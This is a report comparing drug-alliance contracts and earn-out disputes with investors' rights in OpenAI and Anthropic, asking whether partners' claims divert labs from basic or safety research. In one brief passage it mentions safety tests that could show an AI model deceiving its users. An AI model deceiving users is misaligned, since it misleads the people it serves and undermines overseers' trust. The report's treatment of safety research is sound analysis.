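ALXN1830 reduced the targeted antibodies by 66%, less than two competing drugs did. But it had caused no serious side effects in the trial, and Alexion expected to be first to market in two other diseases. Zurn held that a typical company would have gathered more data, and that ending the programme therefore breached the contract.

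The April 2020 funding cut also fell short of the required effort, because a typical company would not have had a "ten launches by 2023" campaign to protect. But Zurn awarded nothing for this breach. The shareholders couldn't show that the delay had lost them a milestone, since the pandemic and the contaminated supply had also caused delays. Underfunding may therefore be harder to remedy than termination, because the lab has to prove what would have happened with more money.

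The result depended heavily on the wording of the contract. Cephalon bought Ception Therapeutics in 2010, with up to $400 million in later payments, and in April 2024 the same court found that it had met its obligations, according to Cadwalader's *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies “Commercially Reasonable Efforts” in Earn-Out Provisions*. As Zurn explains, Cephalon's contract let it consider the cost of the work, including the milestone payments and other possible uses of the money. Alexion's contract gave it much less room to consider its own interests. It could refuse to act against prudent business judgment, but its merger savings were not a factor that a typical developer would consider.

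Zurn awarded the shareholders $130 million for the first milestone, which she found the drug had already met. That milestone required that antibodies against the drug have no meaningful effect on its performance. In its August 2022 report on the trial, Alexion had found "no impact" on drug levels or on the targeted antibodies. In May 2023, during the lawsuit, Alexion changed "impact" to "reduction".

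In June 2025 the court added more than $180 million for the abandoned programme, according to Goodwin's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million for Breach* (2025). Alexion won a smaller claim in May 2026, when Zurn ruled that Syntimmune had broken a promise about how it manufactured the drug. Alexion had asked for half the purchase price, but Zurn awarded it about $11 million of the replacement costs.

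Before interest, the former shareholders were therefore due about $300 million of a possible $800 million in milestone payments. This was a substantial penalty for Alexion, but it came years after the decision and did not restart the trials.

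## Does a company's claim on results push scientists away from basic research?

There is fairly good evidence that university scientists do less basic research when private money replaces government money, but much less evidence that a company's claim on the results has this effect by itself. A shift towards products should be easier to see in universities than in biotechnology firms, which need a product eventually. Basic research is the normal work of universities, and professors' salaries don't usually depend on a product.

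The Swiss drug company Sandoz signed the first of the two best-known agreements, with the Scripps Research Institute in California. In 1996 Sandoz merged with Ciba-Geigy, ALZA's former partner, to form Novartis, which signed the second with a department at the University of California, Berkeley.

### Sandoz's claim on a whole institute

Sandoz agreed in December 1992 to pay Scripps $300 million over ten years, starting in 1997, for the right of first refusal on its future discoveries. Scripps planned to spend the money on its ongoing basic research and on joint projects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scripps Signs $300-Million Agreement* (1992).

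The claim also covered research that taxpayers had funded. The Roanoke Times put the government's contribution at about $90 million a year, more than 75% of Scripps's research money. Salon's *The $50 million question* (1998) puts it at about 60% of a $120 million budget. On either estimate, Sandoz would have supplied between 25% and 30% of its and the government's combined funding, and received first rights to everything.

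Sandoz would have gained power over the scientists too. Salon reported that it could oversee their consulting work, review their publications and withdraw projects from the institute. The trade publication Pink Sheet listed other terms that worried the National Institutes of Health (NIH), including influence over the direction of research and seats on Scripps's board. According to NIH's lawyers, Sandoz could cancel the agreement if Scripps appointed a chief executive it didn't like. Few of the drug companies in Lerner and Merges's sample had this much control over a biotechnology firm.

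In June 1993 NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, told Congress that the Scripps-Sandoz deal was a "dangerous exception" to normal practice. *Government Denounces Scripps-Sandoz Deal* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reported that the government threatened to take away Scripps's exclusive patent rights. NIH also threatened to cut off about $70 million a year, according to *New Scripps-Sandoz deal near* (BioCentury, 1994). Healy feared that a handful of companies would lock up the major research universities and squeeze out small businesses. BioWorld reported that a Scripps department chairman denied most of her assertions about the contract. Much of the dispute was therefore about who could license the discoveries rather than what the scientists would study.

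The two sides signed a smaller deal in 1994. Pink Sheet's *Scripps/Sandoz Finalized $100 Mil. Agreement Slated to Take Effect in 1997* is the source for the payments in the table, and Salon is the source for the rights.

| | Original agreement | Revised agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years | 5 years, with an option for 5 more |
| General funding per year | $18 million | $13 million |
| Funding for specific work per year | $12 million | $7 million |
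| Claim on inventions | First rights to all | Review of all, right to license nearly half |
| Control over scientists' activities | Consulting, publications and projects | None |

Sandoz gave up all control over the scientists and still agreed to pay two thirds as much per year as under the original terms. It may have cared mainly about seeing discoveries first, although NIH's threats left it little chance of keeping the other rights. The original terms never took effect, so nobody knows whether Sandoz would have used them to change Scripps's research.

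### NIH's advice to universities

NIH then reviewed 375 agreements between companies and the institutions it funded. Its guidance, *Developing Sponsored Research Agreements* (1994), advised institutions to protect scientists' freedom to choose their projects and collaborators. It called an agreement that let a company direct an institution's research mission "inappropriate".

The guidance recommended closer scrutiny of an agreement if any of these applied:

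- The company would pay at least $5 million in any one year, or $50 million in total.
- The company would supply more than 20% of the institution's research funding.
- The company's licensing rights would cover everything that a major group, such as a department, produced, or a substantial part of the institution's expected output.
- The agreement would last five years or more.

NIH also wanted a company's rights to be in proportion to its funding. Its extreme example of what to avoid was a company that pays 5% of an institution's costs, reviews all of its inventions and gets first rights to half the results. Under the revised Scripps agreement, which was milder but somewhat similar, Sandoz would provide about a fifth of the money it and the government contributed, review everything and be able to license nearly half.

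To keep companies from shelving inventions, NIH suggested that a company's option on an invention should normally last no more than six months. If the company declined, it should not get a second chance by matching another firm's offer. This was advice, and institutions did not have to submit their agreements for review.

### Novartis's claim on a Berkeley department

In November 1998 Novartis agreed to pay Berkeley's Department of Plant and Microbial Biology $25 million over five years. Rudy and Ten Eyck (2006), in *Institutional and/versus commercial media coverage*, describe how the department would distribute $5 million a year through an internal competition. The scientists also got access to Novartis's private plant-gene databases.

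In exchange, Novartis received the first right to negotiate licences on a share of the department's discoveries. That share matched the company's share of the department's research funding, which was 30% in the first year, according to *Berkeley-Novartis Agreement* on the website of Gordon Rausser, the dean who arranged the deal. As at Scripps, the company could choose discoveries that other funders had paid for, unless those funders had excluded them.

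Berkeley's agreement with Novartis met NIH's thresholds for closer scrutiny on money and length, and arguably on breadth. Berkeley's officials said it followed NIH's principles because Novartis could take no more than a third of the inventions. Blumenstyk (2004) reported that the outside reviewers disagreed because the company could look at all the inventions and pick the best.

Novartis also had a say in which research to fund. Under the proposal Salon described, three Novartis scientists and three Berkeley professors would write the guidelines for the research programme. A second committee of three Berkeley professors and two Novartis scientists would choose the projects, so Novartis could argue for a project but could not outvote the university.

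Joe Hancock, a plant pathologist at Berkeley, feared that biological control would lose funding and students. This field looks for natural ways to control pests, which seldom produce anything a company can sell. Rausser replied that without the deal, Novartis would "cherry pick the faculty", signing up individual professors who would then answer only to the company.

Incentive theory suggests that the effect on the department should have been small. Novartis paid a fixed amount each year, so no milestone payment rewarded work on a product. Scientists also could not escape the company's claim by switching to a government-funded project, which removed one motive for project substitution. If Novartis steered the research, it probably did so through the committees or because scientists wanted to please it.

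### What the outside review found

Berkeley's Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, commissioned a review of the Novartis agreement from a ten-person team at Michigan State University led by the sociologist Lawrence Busch. The team found no serious wrongdoing in the research, and Busch said that neither the worst fears nor the greatest hopes had come true. Rudy and Ten Eyck, who worked on the review, later wrote that the agreement had "very little impact" on the department. IPBiz's *Busch report on Novartis/Berkeley research arrangement* (2004) reports that an internal review had reached a similar conclusion in January 2003.

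Syngenta, which took over the agreement after Novartis spun off its agricultural business in 2000, made little use of its rights. Dalton (2003) reported in *Syngenta ends plant-research deal with Berkeley* that the company reviewed about 375 research abstracts. Berkeley sought patents on 20 of the department's inventions, and Syngenta expressed interest in six but licensed none.

The patents do contain one hint of a shift away from basic research. Ten of the 20 inventions came at least partly from research the company supported, but its money made up 27% of the department's sponsored-research budget. Per dollar, the company's money was linked to about 2.7 times as many inventions as the rest of the budget. The committee may have favoured work that was closer to a product. But this is weak evidence, because many professors received some of the company's money, and an invention counts towards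 the ten even if the company paid for only a small part of the research behind it.

The review also had trouble measuring research direction. It drew on interviews with 85 people, including 45 professors, but scientists don't always notice what influences their choice of topic. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* (2021) raises this objection to interview studies in general and notes that earlier studies disagree about whether business ties skew academic research. Robert Spear, who had helped lead the Academic Senate when the deal began, was disappointed that the reviewers had not looked more directly at whether professors' priorities had shifted.

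Hancock's fear about biological control would have been hard to test because Berkeley had already merged its biological control researchers into a large mixed department during reorganizations in the 1980s and 1990s. If the field declined further after 1998, Novartis might have been only part of the reason.

The reviewers did raise a concern about one scientist's tenure case. Ignacio Chapela, a microbial ecologist in another department of the same college, had publicly opposed the agreement. His department voted 32 to 1 to give him tenure, but Berkeley refused in late 2003 before later granting it. The reviewers had "little doubt" that the Novartis relationship played a part in the refusal, though they took no position on whether he deserved tenure. If young scientists concluded that they could lose their jobs for criticizing a partner, some may have avoided research that would embarrass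 it. Interviews with the professors who received the money would probably not reveal this effect.

### When private money replaces government money

Studying many scientists at once can reveal changes that are hard to see in one department. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) linked 2001–2017 grant records from 22 American universities to patents, biomedical publications and tax records. They looked for federal research programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in a single year and later recovered. Such temporary cuts are more likely to result from budget politics than from a shortage of new ideas in the field.

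The study found 61 programmes with a cut of this kind. It compared about 1,300 researchers who had received more than half their funding from these programmes with 16,700 who relied on programmes without such cuts. The two groups had similar funding, patents and publications before the cuts.

| Outcome | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Researcher's total funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | Up 29% |
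| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | Down about 80% |

The lost publications were mainly the more basic and more cited ones. The additional patents tended to get few citations, and companies were more likely to own them. When a company owned a researcher's patent, it also funded the research in over 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

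The effects came from researchers who had not recently won a grant and so needed new money soon. This supports the view that the cuts caused the changes. Similarly, biotechnology labs that are short of cash give up more control.

The figures for patents and start-ups rest on far less data than the fall in publications, because patents and start-ups are rare. In an average year, about 2 in 1,000 researchers in the sample were inventors on a patent, and about the same proportion worked at a brand-new high-tech company, which is how the study measures founding a start-up. A group of 1,300 such researchers would include about three of each per year and produce about 390 publications.

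Babina and colleagues consider three explanations: researchers had less money, federal agencies are more willing than companies to fund basic research, and companies claim the results. They think the third fits best because less money alone should not increase patenting, and a move to applied work alone should not reduce start-ups. Companies' research contracts usually give them broad rights to the results, while federal grants typically leave researchers free to use their discoveries in their own firms.

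This convincingly explains who owns the discoveries, but it explains the loss of basic research less well. If federal agencies pay for more basic research than companies do, a cut in federal money would reduce basic research even if no company asked for rights. The study's private funding also includes some money from nonprofits, which may make no commercial claim. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to compare researchers who received similar company money with and without a claim on their results.

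The source of funding also seems to affect careers. *The Color of Money*, an earlier version of the study by Babina, He and colleagues, found that researchers with a larger share of federal funding were more likely to stay in academia and less likely to join an established company.

### Choosing topics without owning the results

Companies can also influence research by deciding what to pay for. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (2019) describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of projects that food companies sponsored. About 40% of the projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and only 10% at highly processed food. A food company has little use for a licence on a finding about exercise, but it may benefit if people blame obesity on inactivity. Comparable figures for publicly funded research would make it easier to judge how much the companies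 changed the mix of topics studied.

In November 2018, a month after Canada legalized cannabis, two universities announced research chairs funded by cannabis companies. Their topics included medical uses, growing the plants in cold climates and making cannabis compounds in a laboratory, according to *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* (2023). Other researchers might have chosen some of these topics too, but all of them could help the companies sell more. *The 'snowball effect'* cites a review by Fabbri and colleagues, which concluded that industry funding can move whole fields towards commercially useful topics.

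Companies often get control over topics together with a claim on the results. The Center for American Progress's *Big Oil Goes Back to College* (2010) examined ten agreements between energy companies and American universities. In eight, the companies largely defined the overall research agenda. In eight, the university neither kept majority control over the choice of projects nor required independent peer review. Seven gave the companies broad exclusive rights to the results from the start. If research under such agreements becomes more applied, it is hard to tell whether the claim on results or the control over topics caused the shift.

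### When company money adds to basic research

Company money can add to other funding rather than replace it. Robert Price, a senior research official at Berkeley, told Dalton that the Novartis money had funded "a lot of blue-sky research that would not otherwise have taken place." He had reason to defend the deal, but the department's research funding did rise during it. Funding also rose in another Berkeley biology department and in a plant-biology department at Michigan State, so some of the increase might have happened without the deal.

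Differences in other funding may help explain why Berkeley's experience looks better than what Babina and colleagues found. The researchers in their study turned to private money after losing government grants, and their total funding still fell. Berkeley's scientists received company money while their other support remained strong, so they had less need to give up basic work for it.

A company can also benefit from basic research, and drug companies that encouraged it seem to have been more productive. A company that already has people who can develop products may gain more from a university that keeps doing basic research. However, the evidence comes from companies' own laboratories, where a company captures more of the benefit than from a university's published work.

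A partner's interest in basic research can also be temporary. Syngenta let the Berkeley agreement expire in November 2003, although the university would have liked to renew it. Simon Bright, a Syngenta manager, told Dalton that the company was now "focusing on moving discoveries in the pipeline to products."

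## What rights do investors hold in AI labs, and how do they compare with drug alliances?

Investors' rights in AI labs tend to cover more of the lab's work than a drug company's rights in an alliance do, but they give the investor less power over it. A drug company typically takes an exclusive licence to one drug and can decide whether anybody develops it. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can also sell them and chooses its own research. Investors' main leverage over AI labs has been the supply of computing power, which has no close counterpart in drug development.

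### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI

OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The two companies have rewritten their agreement several times since. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), is the best source for the earlier terms. The later terms come from the companies' joint announcement of 28 October 2025 and OpenAI's announcement of an amendment on 27 April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

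| | 2019 | 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to sell | Microsoft alone sells the partnership's new technology | Exclusive licence, but OpenAI keeps identical rights | Exclusive until AGI; models and products through 2032 | Non-exclusive; models and products through 2032 |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | OpenAI plans to license only "pre-AGI" technology | Outside the licence | Inside the licence; a panel must verify any claim to have reached it | Not mentioned |
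| Research methods | Not disclosed | OpenAI must disclose some information; details redacted | Microsoft has rights until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that is sooner | Not mentioned |
| Revenue share | Not disclosed | Each company pays the other | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030 and up to a cap |
| Cloud services | Microsoft is the exclusive supplier | Microsoft is the exclusive supplier | OpenAI commits to a further $250 billion but can buy elsewhere | Products launch first on Microsoft's cloud, but OpenAI can sell them on any |

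The 2019 terms put OpenAI in much the same position as a small drug lab. A 2021 revision let OpenAI sell some of the technology directly. By 2023, it could not give a third company the same rights Microsoft held. It could still build and sell its own products, including ChatGPT, which most drug labs cannot do after granting an exclusive licence.

The 2023 licence excluded AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This exclusion was unusual because AGI is much harder to identify than the invented drug lab's carve-outs, which already existed. OpenAI had also said that its non-profit's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The lab could therefore end its partner's claim on its most valuable work by declaring that it had reached AGI.

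The October 2025 agreement removed much of that power, because an independent panel would check any declaration of AGI and Microsoft would keep its rights to later models. But a verified declaration would still have ended the revenue share. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of its sales (the companies have not published the percentage) and expected another $100 billion of sales under the agreement. A finding of AGI would have saved OpenAI $20 billion and cost Microsoft as much, so both had a large financial interest in a scientific judgement.

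Since April 2026 the payments no longer depend on technical progress, which removes this conflict. OpenAI pays a percentage of the covered sales, up to a total cap. With a 20% share and an invented cap of $40 billion, it would reach the cap after $200 billion of sales. If OpenAI expects to pass that point regardless of which projects it chooses, the payments resemble a fixed debt and don't make one project more attractive than another. If it expects to fall short, it still pays 20 cents on every extra dollar of covered sales.

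The October 2025 agreement also separated research from models and products. "Research" meant the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems, along with models meant only for internal use. Microsoft's rights to these would expire by the end of 2030. Its rights to other models' designs and weights (the numbers that determine a model's output) would last through 2032. A drug company on similar terms would keep the antibody but eventually lose access to the lab's unpublished methods. OpenAI's announcement of the April 2026 amendment mentions only models and products, so it is unclear whether the rule on research methods still applies.

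Microsoft gave up some of its rights over OpenAI's computing supply in two steps. In January 2025 it exchanged exclusivity for a right of first refusal on new capacity, but remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses the models. It also let OpenAI build capacity with other firms, mainly for research and training, which allowed the Stargate data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX to go ahead. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in the same agreement as the $250 billion commitment. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's computing contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how firmly they bind OpenAI.

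### Influence without control

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. UK merger law distinguishes between material influence over a company's policy, the practical ability to determine that policy, and full legal control. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019.

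Little of this influence came from votes or board seats. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement dropped the right. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the board announced Altman's dismissal. It then offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff, and the CMA found that he might not have returned without this support. But most of the staff had also threatened to resign, so the CMA described Microsoft as an influential actor rather than the driver of events. After Altman's return, Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

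The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft could also use its supply of computing power to put significant pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft's conduct, the details of which are redacted in the published decision, hampered OpenAI's sales and its work with certain companies that used other clouds.

Microsoft's commercial rights also mattered. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. In other cases OpenAI had more freedom. Microsoft seems to have been content with OpenAI making a deal with Apple, and OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's own business customers.

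All of these examples concern sales. On research, the CMA states that OpenAI decides which models to develop and what to study. OpenAI told the regulator that it alone divided its resources between research, safety work and commercial products, but it was arguing at the time that Microsoft could not even influence it. In September 2024 OpenAI described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs, which the CMA redacted. The legal test also concerns a company's behaviour in the market, so a finding that Microsoft didn't control OpenAI's commercial policy doesn't establish how far Microsoft influenced its choice of research.

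### What the FTC found in three partnerships

FTC staff saw contracts and internal documents, up to September 2024, from Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, Amazon's with Anthropic, and Google's with Anthropic. They removed the names from many findings, so it is often impossible to tell which partnership had which term.

At least one agreement let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. The FTC's staff also note that one person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. A shared director can pass on a partner's wishes without any contractual right, though the FTC's report contains no evidence that this one did.

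In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its own customers. More than one agreement restricted the lab's ability to share the benefits of the partnership with other companies.

The cloud companies also learned a great deal about how the labs worked. One early plan for collaboration included "pretraining algorithmic insights", or lessons about the first and largest stage of training a model. Employees who worked inside the other company were "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology, according to another document. One cloud company could access its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. A drug company that licenses an antibody also receives the lab's data, but it rarely uses that data to build a rival to the whole lab.

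In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) objected to the report's last main chapter, though he had voted to publish the report. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. The chapter discusses whether the partnerships could limit rivals' access to computing power and talent, or make it harder for labs to change suppliers. Ferguson considered this speculation because the staff had spent less than a year studying only three partnerships. He did not object to the description of the contracts, and said the company documents added valuable insights.

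### Amazon's and Google's money for Anthropic

Amazon and Google have almost no formal say in how Anthropic is run. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, strategic business partners are the main holders of its Class N shares, which carry votes only where the law requires them. An independent trust can elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

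The filing also describes money that Amazon and Google will provide only if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Most of the terms below come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), and the newer figure for Google's cloud contract comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought in spring 2026 | About $5 billion | About $10 billion |
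| Further money available | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Up to $20 billion, until December 2030 |
| What it depends on | Milestones for computing capacity | Revenue over the previous twelve months, and conditions in other computing contracts |
| Limit on ownership, which the investor can waive | 12% | 14.99% |
| Anthropic's minimum cloud spending | $110.0 billion | $121.3 billion |

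Nobody outside the companies knows how demanding these conditions are. Google's revenue targets, Amazon's units of capacity and several of the prices at which the money would convert into shares are blacked out in the published contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets, according to Zinner. Google may defer the funding if Anthropic misses a target.

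Accounts also differ on the total. Rijo reports that $30 billion of Google's money depends on revenue targets, while Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts Amazon's conditional money at up to $20 billion. Anthropic (2026) said its May funding round included $15 billion that the cloud companies had already committed, including $5 billion from Amazon. If the other $10 billion came from Google, that would explain both differences.

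These instalments resemble milestone payments, but an AI lab loses less by missing one. A drug lab that earns a $20 million milestone gives up nothing more for the money. Anthropic gives Amazon shares or notes in return for each $5 billion, so missing a target costs it only the difference between Amazon's terms and those another investor would offer. It can probably find other investors. The Associated Press put Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 at about $81 billion, more than twice what Amazon's and Google's remaining instalments could provide. Anthropic also decides whether to request Google's money, whereas the partner holds the option in the invented drug alliance.

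EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that Google also has an option to buy $10 billion of non-voting shares at the public offering price. Any purchase would reduce the money available to Anthropic later.

Anthropic's cloud bills probably put it under more pressure to sell than the instalments do. Whether or not it uses the capacity, it must spend at least $276.2 billion with the three cloud companies, including Microsoft, which is also an investor. Spread evenly over the contracts, which run until 2033 or 2036, this comes to roughly $35 billion a year at first. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. It can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, although it can also cancel some undelivered capacity under Microsoft's. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the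 hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave much more easily. However, researchers also need computing capacity, and Anthropic can use it for safety experiments as well as for serving customers.

The same investors help sell Anthropic's models. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) quotes passages of the filing that describe joint selling, in which Anthropic contracts directly with customers and pays each cloud company a fee. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026). In a drug alliance, the partner usually makes the sale and pays the lab a royalty.

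It is harder to establish whether Amazon or Google may build on Anthropic's technology. Of the three partnerships the FTC studied, one involved OpenAI and two involved Anthropic. More than one gave the cloud company access to core technology, so at least one of Anthropic's investors had such access in 2024. The details remain confidential. Even some large contracts are hard to trace. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identified 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, only four of which were named in both sides' filings.

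Amazon has also become an investor in OpenAI. In February 2026 it announced a $50 billion investment, with $15 billion to come first and $35 billion to follow once conditions that the announcement did not specify were met. AIStockWire counts $248 billion of computing contracts between Amazon and the two labs, which leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI after subtracting Anthropic's minimum. Much less is known about OpenAI's terms with Amazon because OpenAI had not published a filing like Anthropic's by mid-November.

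### How the terms compare

The table compares these agreements with a typical drug alliance. The drug column draws on Goodwin's review of 2025 deals and the 200 older contracts that Lerner and Merges studied.

| | Drug alliance | Microsoft and OpenAI, since April 2026 | Amazon, Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit licensed | One drug or a few, for specified uses | OpenAI's models and products through 2032 | Models sold through the investors' clouds; rights to core technology undisclosed |
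| Exclusivity | Usually exclusive | Non-exclusive | Anthropic sells through all three large clouds |
| Who decides what continues | Usually the partner, for the licensed drug | OpenAI, according to the CMA's 2025 decision | Anthropic, whose investors' shares carry almost no votes |
| Milestones | Trials, approval and sales | None disclosed | Computing capacity for Amazon, mainly revenue for Google |
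| Exit | The partner can often leave, and rights may return to the lab | Licence ends after 2032; other exit terms undisclosed | Anthropic can leave its cloud contracts only after a serious breach |

A cloud company also stands to lose less from failure than a drug company does. If a Phase III trial fails, most of the money is gone. One cloud company in the FTC's study reasoned that if its partner lab defaulted, it could recover its spending by reselling the computing equipment or using it internally. Such a partner should have less reason to monitor the lab's research to protect its investment, but it still has a reason to want the lab to use a lot of computing power, whatever the research is for.

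### Where the analogy breaks down

A field-of-use limit can stop an antibody licence from covering a lab's cancer research, but such a limit is hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model. The same model writes software and answers medical questions, and a method that makes it more honest affects every product built on it. Microsoft's licence is therefore closer to Gilead's option on Galapagos's whole pipeline than to an ordinary drug alliance.

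Such broad rights may make the partner less inclined to steer the lab's research. In Lerner and Malmendier's model, side research leaves the partner worse off. But if OpenAI's side research improves its next AI model, Microsoft receives that model too. Microsoft has much less to gain from research that only improves understanding, or whose benefits will come after 2032.

Drug development also has stages that outsiders can recognize, such as the start of a Phase II trial, and a regulator reviews the evidence. AI development has no standard sequence of stages, so investors tie money to things they can count, such as revenue or computing capacity. These are poor measures of research quality. A revenue target favours products over safety experiments, while a capacity milestone favours neither, since both can use the chips. The revenue target also applies continuously, whereas a drug lab that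 has just reached a milestone may have two years before the next one.

The absence of such stages also affects safety research. A drug company must test basic safety before it can sell anything, whatever the contract says. If neither customers nor regulators require an AI lab to do a particular safety study, the study has to compete with other uses of the lab's money.

Shelving is mostly not a problem with software. Microsoft can ignore an OpenAI model without affecting OpenAI's ability to use it, as it could even under the exclusive licence of 2023. The evidence on drug companies that abandoned promising projects is therefore a poor guide to what an AI investor could do with a licence.

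Copying creates a different risk, because the partner may no longer need the lab. In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", along with the people, computing power and data. OpenAI's leadership was in turmoil at the time, so he had good reason to reassure Microsoft's customers. If he was right, Microsoft could have realized most of the technology's value alone. Lerner and Malmendier's model suggests that such a partner can't easily steer a lab by threatening to leave.

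Computing power is different, because two teams can't use the same chip at the same time. When a supplier is short of capacity, its decisions about who gets chips can determine which experiments a lab runs and when. The supply contract is therefore closer than the licence to a drug company's control over trials. But a cloud company can control how much computing power a lab gets more easily than how the lab uses it. The lab can decide how to divide its share unless the contract reserves capacity for particular work, as Microsoft's January 2025 waivers did for training and research.

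Safety work can also help sales, which weakens the analogy with a drug lab's side research. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The FTC's staff describe this as a way to align chatbots with human preferences, and it also makes chatbots more useful to customers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, work on one task makes the other easier, so a reward for sales can increase work on both.

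An investor who wants revenue has good reason to support safety research that makes today's product reliable, but not necessarily other kinds. A test that shows a model deceiving its users may delay a launch, and a theory of how to control much more capable systems may have no customers for years. The drug analogy is most useful for research that won't earn a payment soon, like the invented lab's finding about nerve cells.

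### Did OpenAI gain control by becoming richer?

OpenAI's recent history appears to fit Lerner and Merges's finding that labs with more money keep more control. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors, including some new ones, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from banks. The CMA concluded that this had made OpenAI less financially dependent on Microsoft. In January 2025, Microsoft relaxed its control over OpenAI's computing power, and it gave up further rights in October 2025 and April 2026. Amazon's $50 billion offer also came two months before the April amendment, which let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud.

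Only the direction of the drug result can carry over to AI labs, not its size. Lerner and Merges's estimate, adjusted for inflation and applied to the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised, would mean about 26 fewer rights for the partner, but the study counted only 25 rights in total.

OpenAI also paid for some of its gains. The January 2025 changes came with a new commitment to buy Microsoft's cloud services, and the October agreement came with one worth $250 billion. Afterward, Microsoft held about 27% of the restructured company, so it would still profit from products it had no exclusive right to sell. These terms are roughly what Aghion and Tirole's model predicts for a lab with enough to offer its partner.

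But Microsoft had other reasons to loosen the terms. OpenAI's demand for computing power had grown rapidly, and a supplier that can't meet all of a customer's needs loses less by letting the customer buy elsewhere. Microsoft also faced scrutiny from competition regulators. It gave up its observer seat and its cloud exclusivity while the CMA was investigating, and the CMA cited the changes in computing supply when it found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Keeping every right might have exposed the partnership to a full merger inquiry.

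Some of the earlier changes don't fit the explanation. OpenAI won the right to sell some of its technology in 2021, and Microsoft lost its right to appoint a director in 2023, even though OpenAI took more of Microsoft's money both times. By then OpenAI's technology had become much more valuable, which may have given it bargaining power that didn't depend on cash. ImmuLogic's case was ambiguous for the same reason.

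Anthropic is another reason for doubt. Amazon and Google reportedly already held non-voting shares in 2024, when Anthropic had far less money than it does now. Its founders seem to have kept control by deciding early which rights they would not sell. Having more money has not freed Anthropic from its suppliers either. In 2026 it agreed to minimum payments that it owes even if it uses less computing power.

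## Have these rights moved AI labs away from safety or basic research?

There is no good public evidence that a partner's commercialization rights have moved an AI lab away from safety or basic research. OpenAI closed two safety teams in 2024, while Microsoft held extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. Earlier, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for the two companies' joint safety board to approve it. But in the available accounts, OpenAI's own executives made the research decisions, and Google DeepMind has also shifted towards products without an outside partner.

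### What would count as evidence

A partner's rights could affect a lab's staffing, use of computing power, publications or model releases. But a change in one of these after the lab signs a contract doesn't prove that the partner caused it, because competition with other labs and the lab's own desire for revenue could lead to the same change.

Suppose a lab licenses its models to a cloud company and then moves 20 of its 100 safety researchers to work on a chatbot. If the cloud company used a contractual right to demand the move, that would be strong evidence that the right drew the lab away from safety research. If a rival had just released a better chatbot, the lab would probably have moved them even without the license. If the lab moved them to please its partner without being told to, there would be no instruction to find, so the best evidence would be a comparison with a similar lab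 that granted no such rights.

If these rights caused a shift away from safety or basic research, the shift should begin after the lab grants a right and weaken when the partner gives it up. It should mainly affect research the partner has little use for, such as work on systems that won't exist until its licence has ended.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

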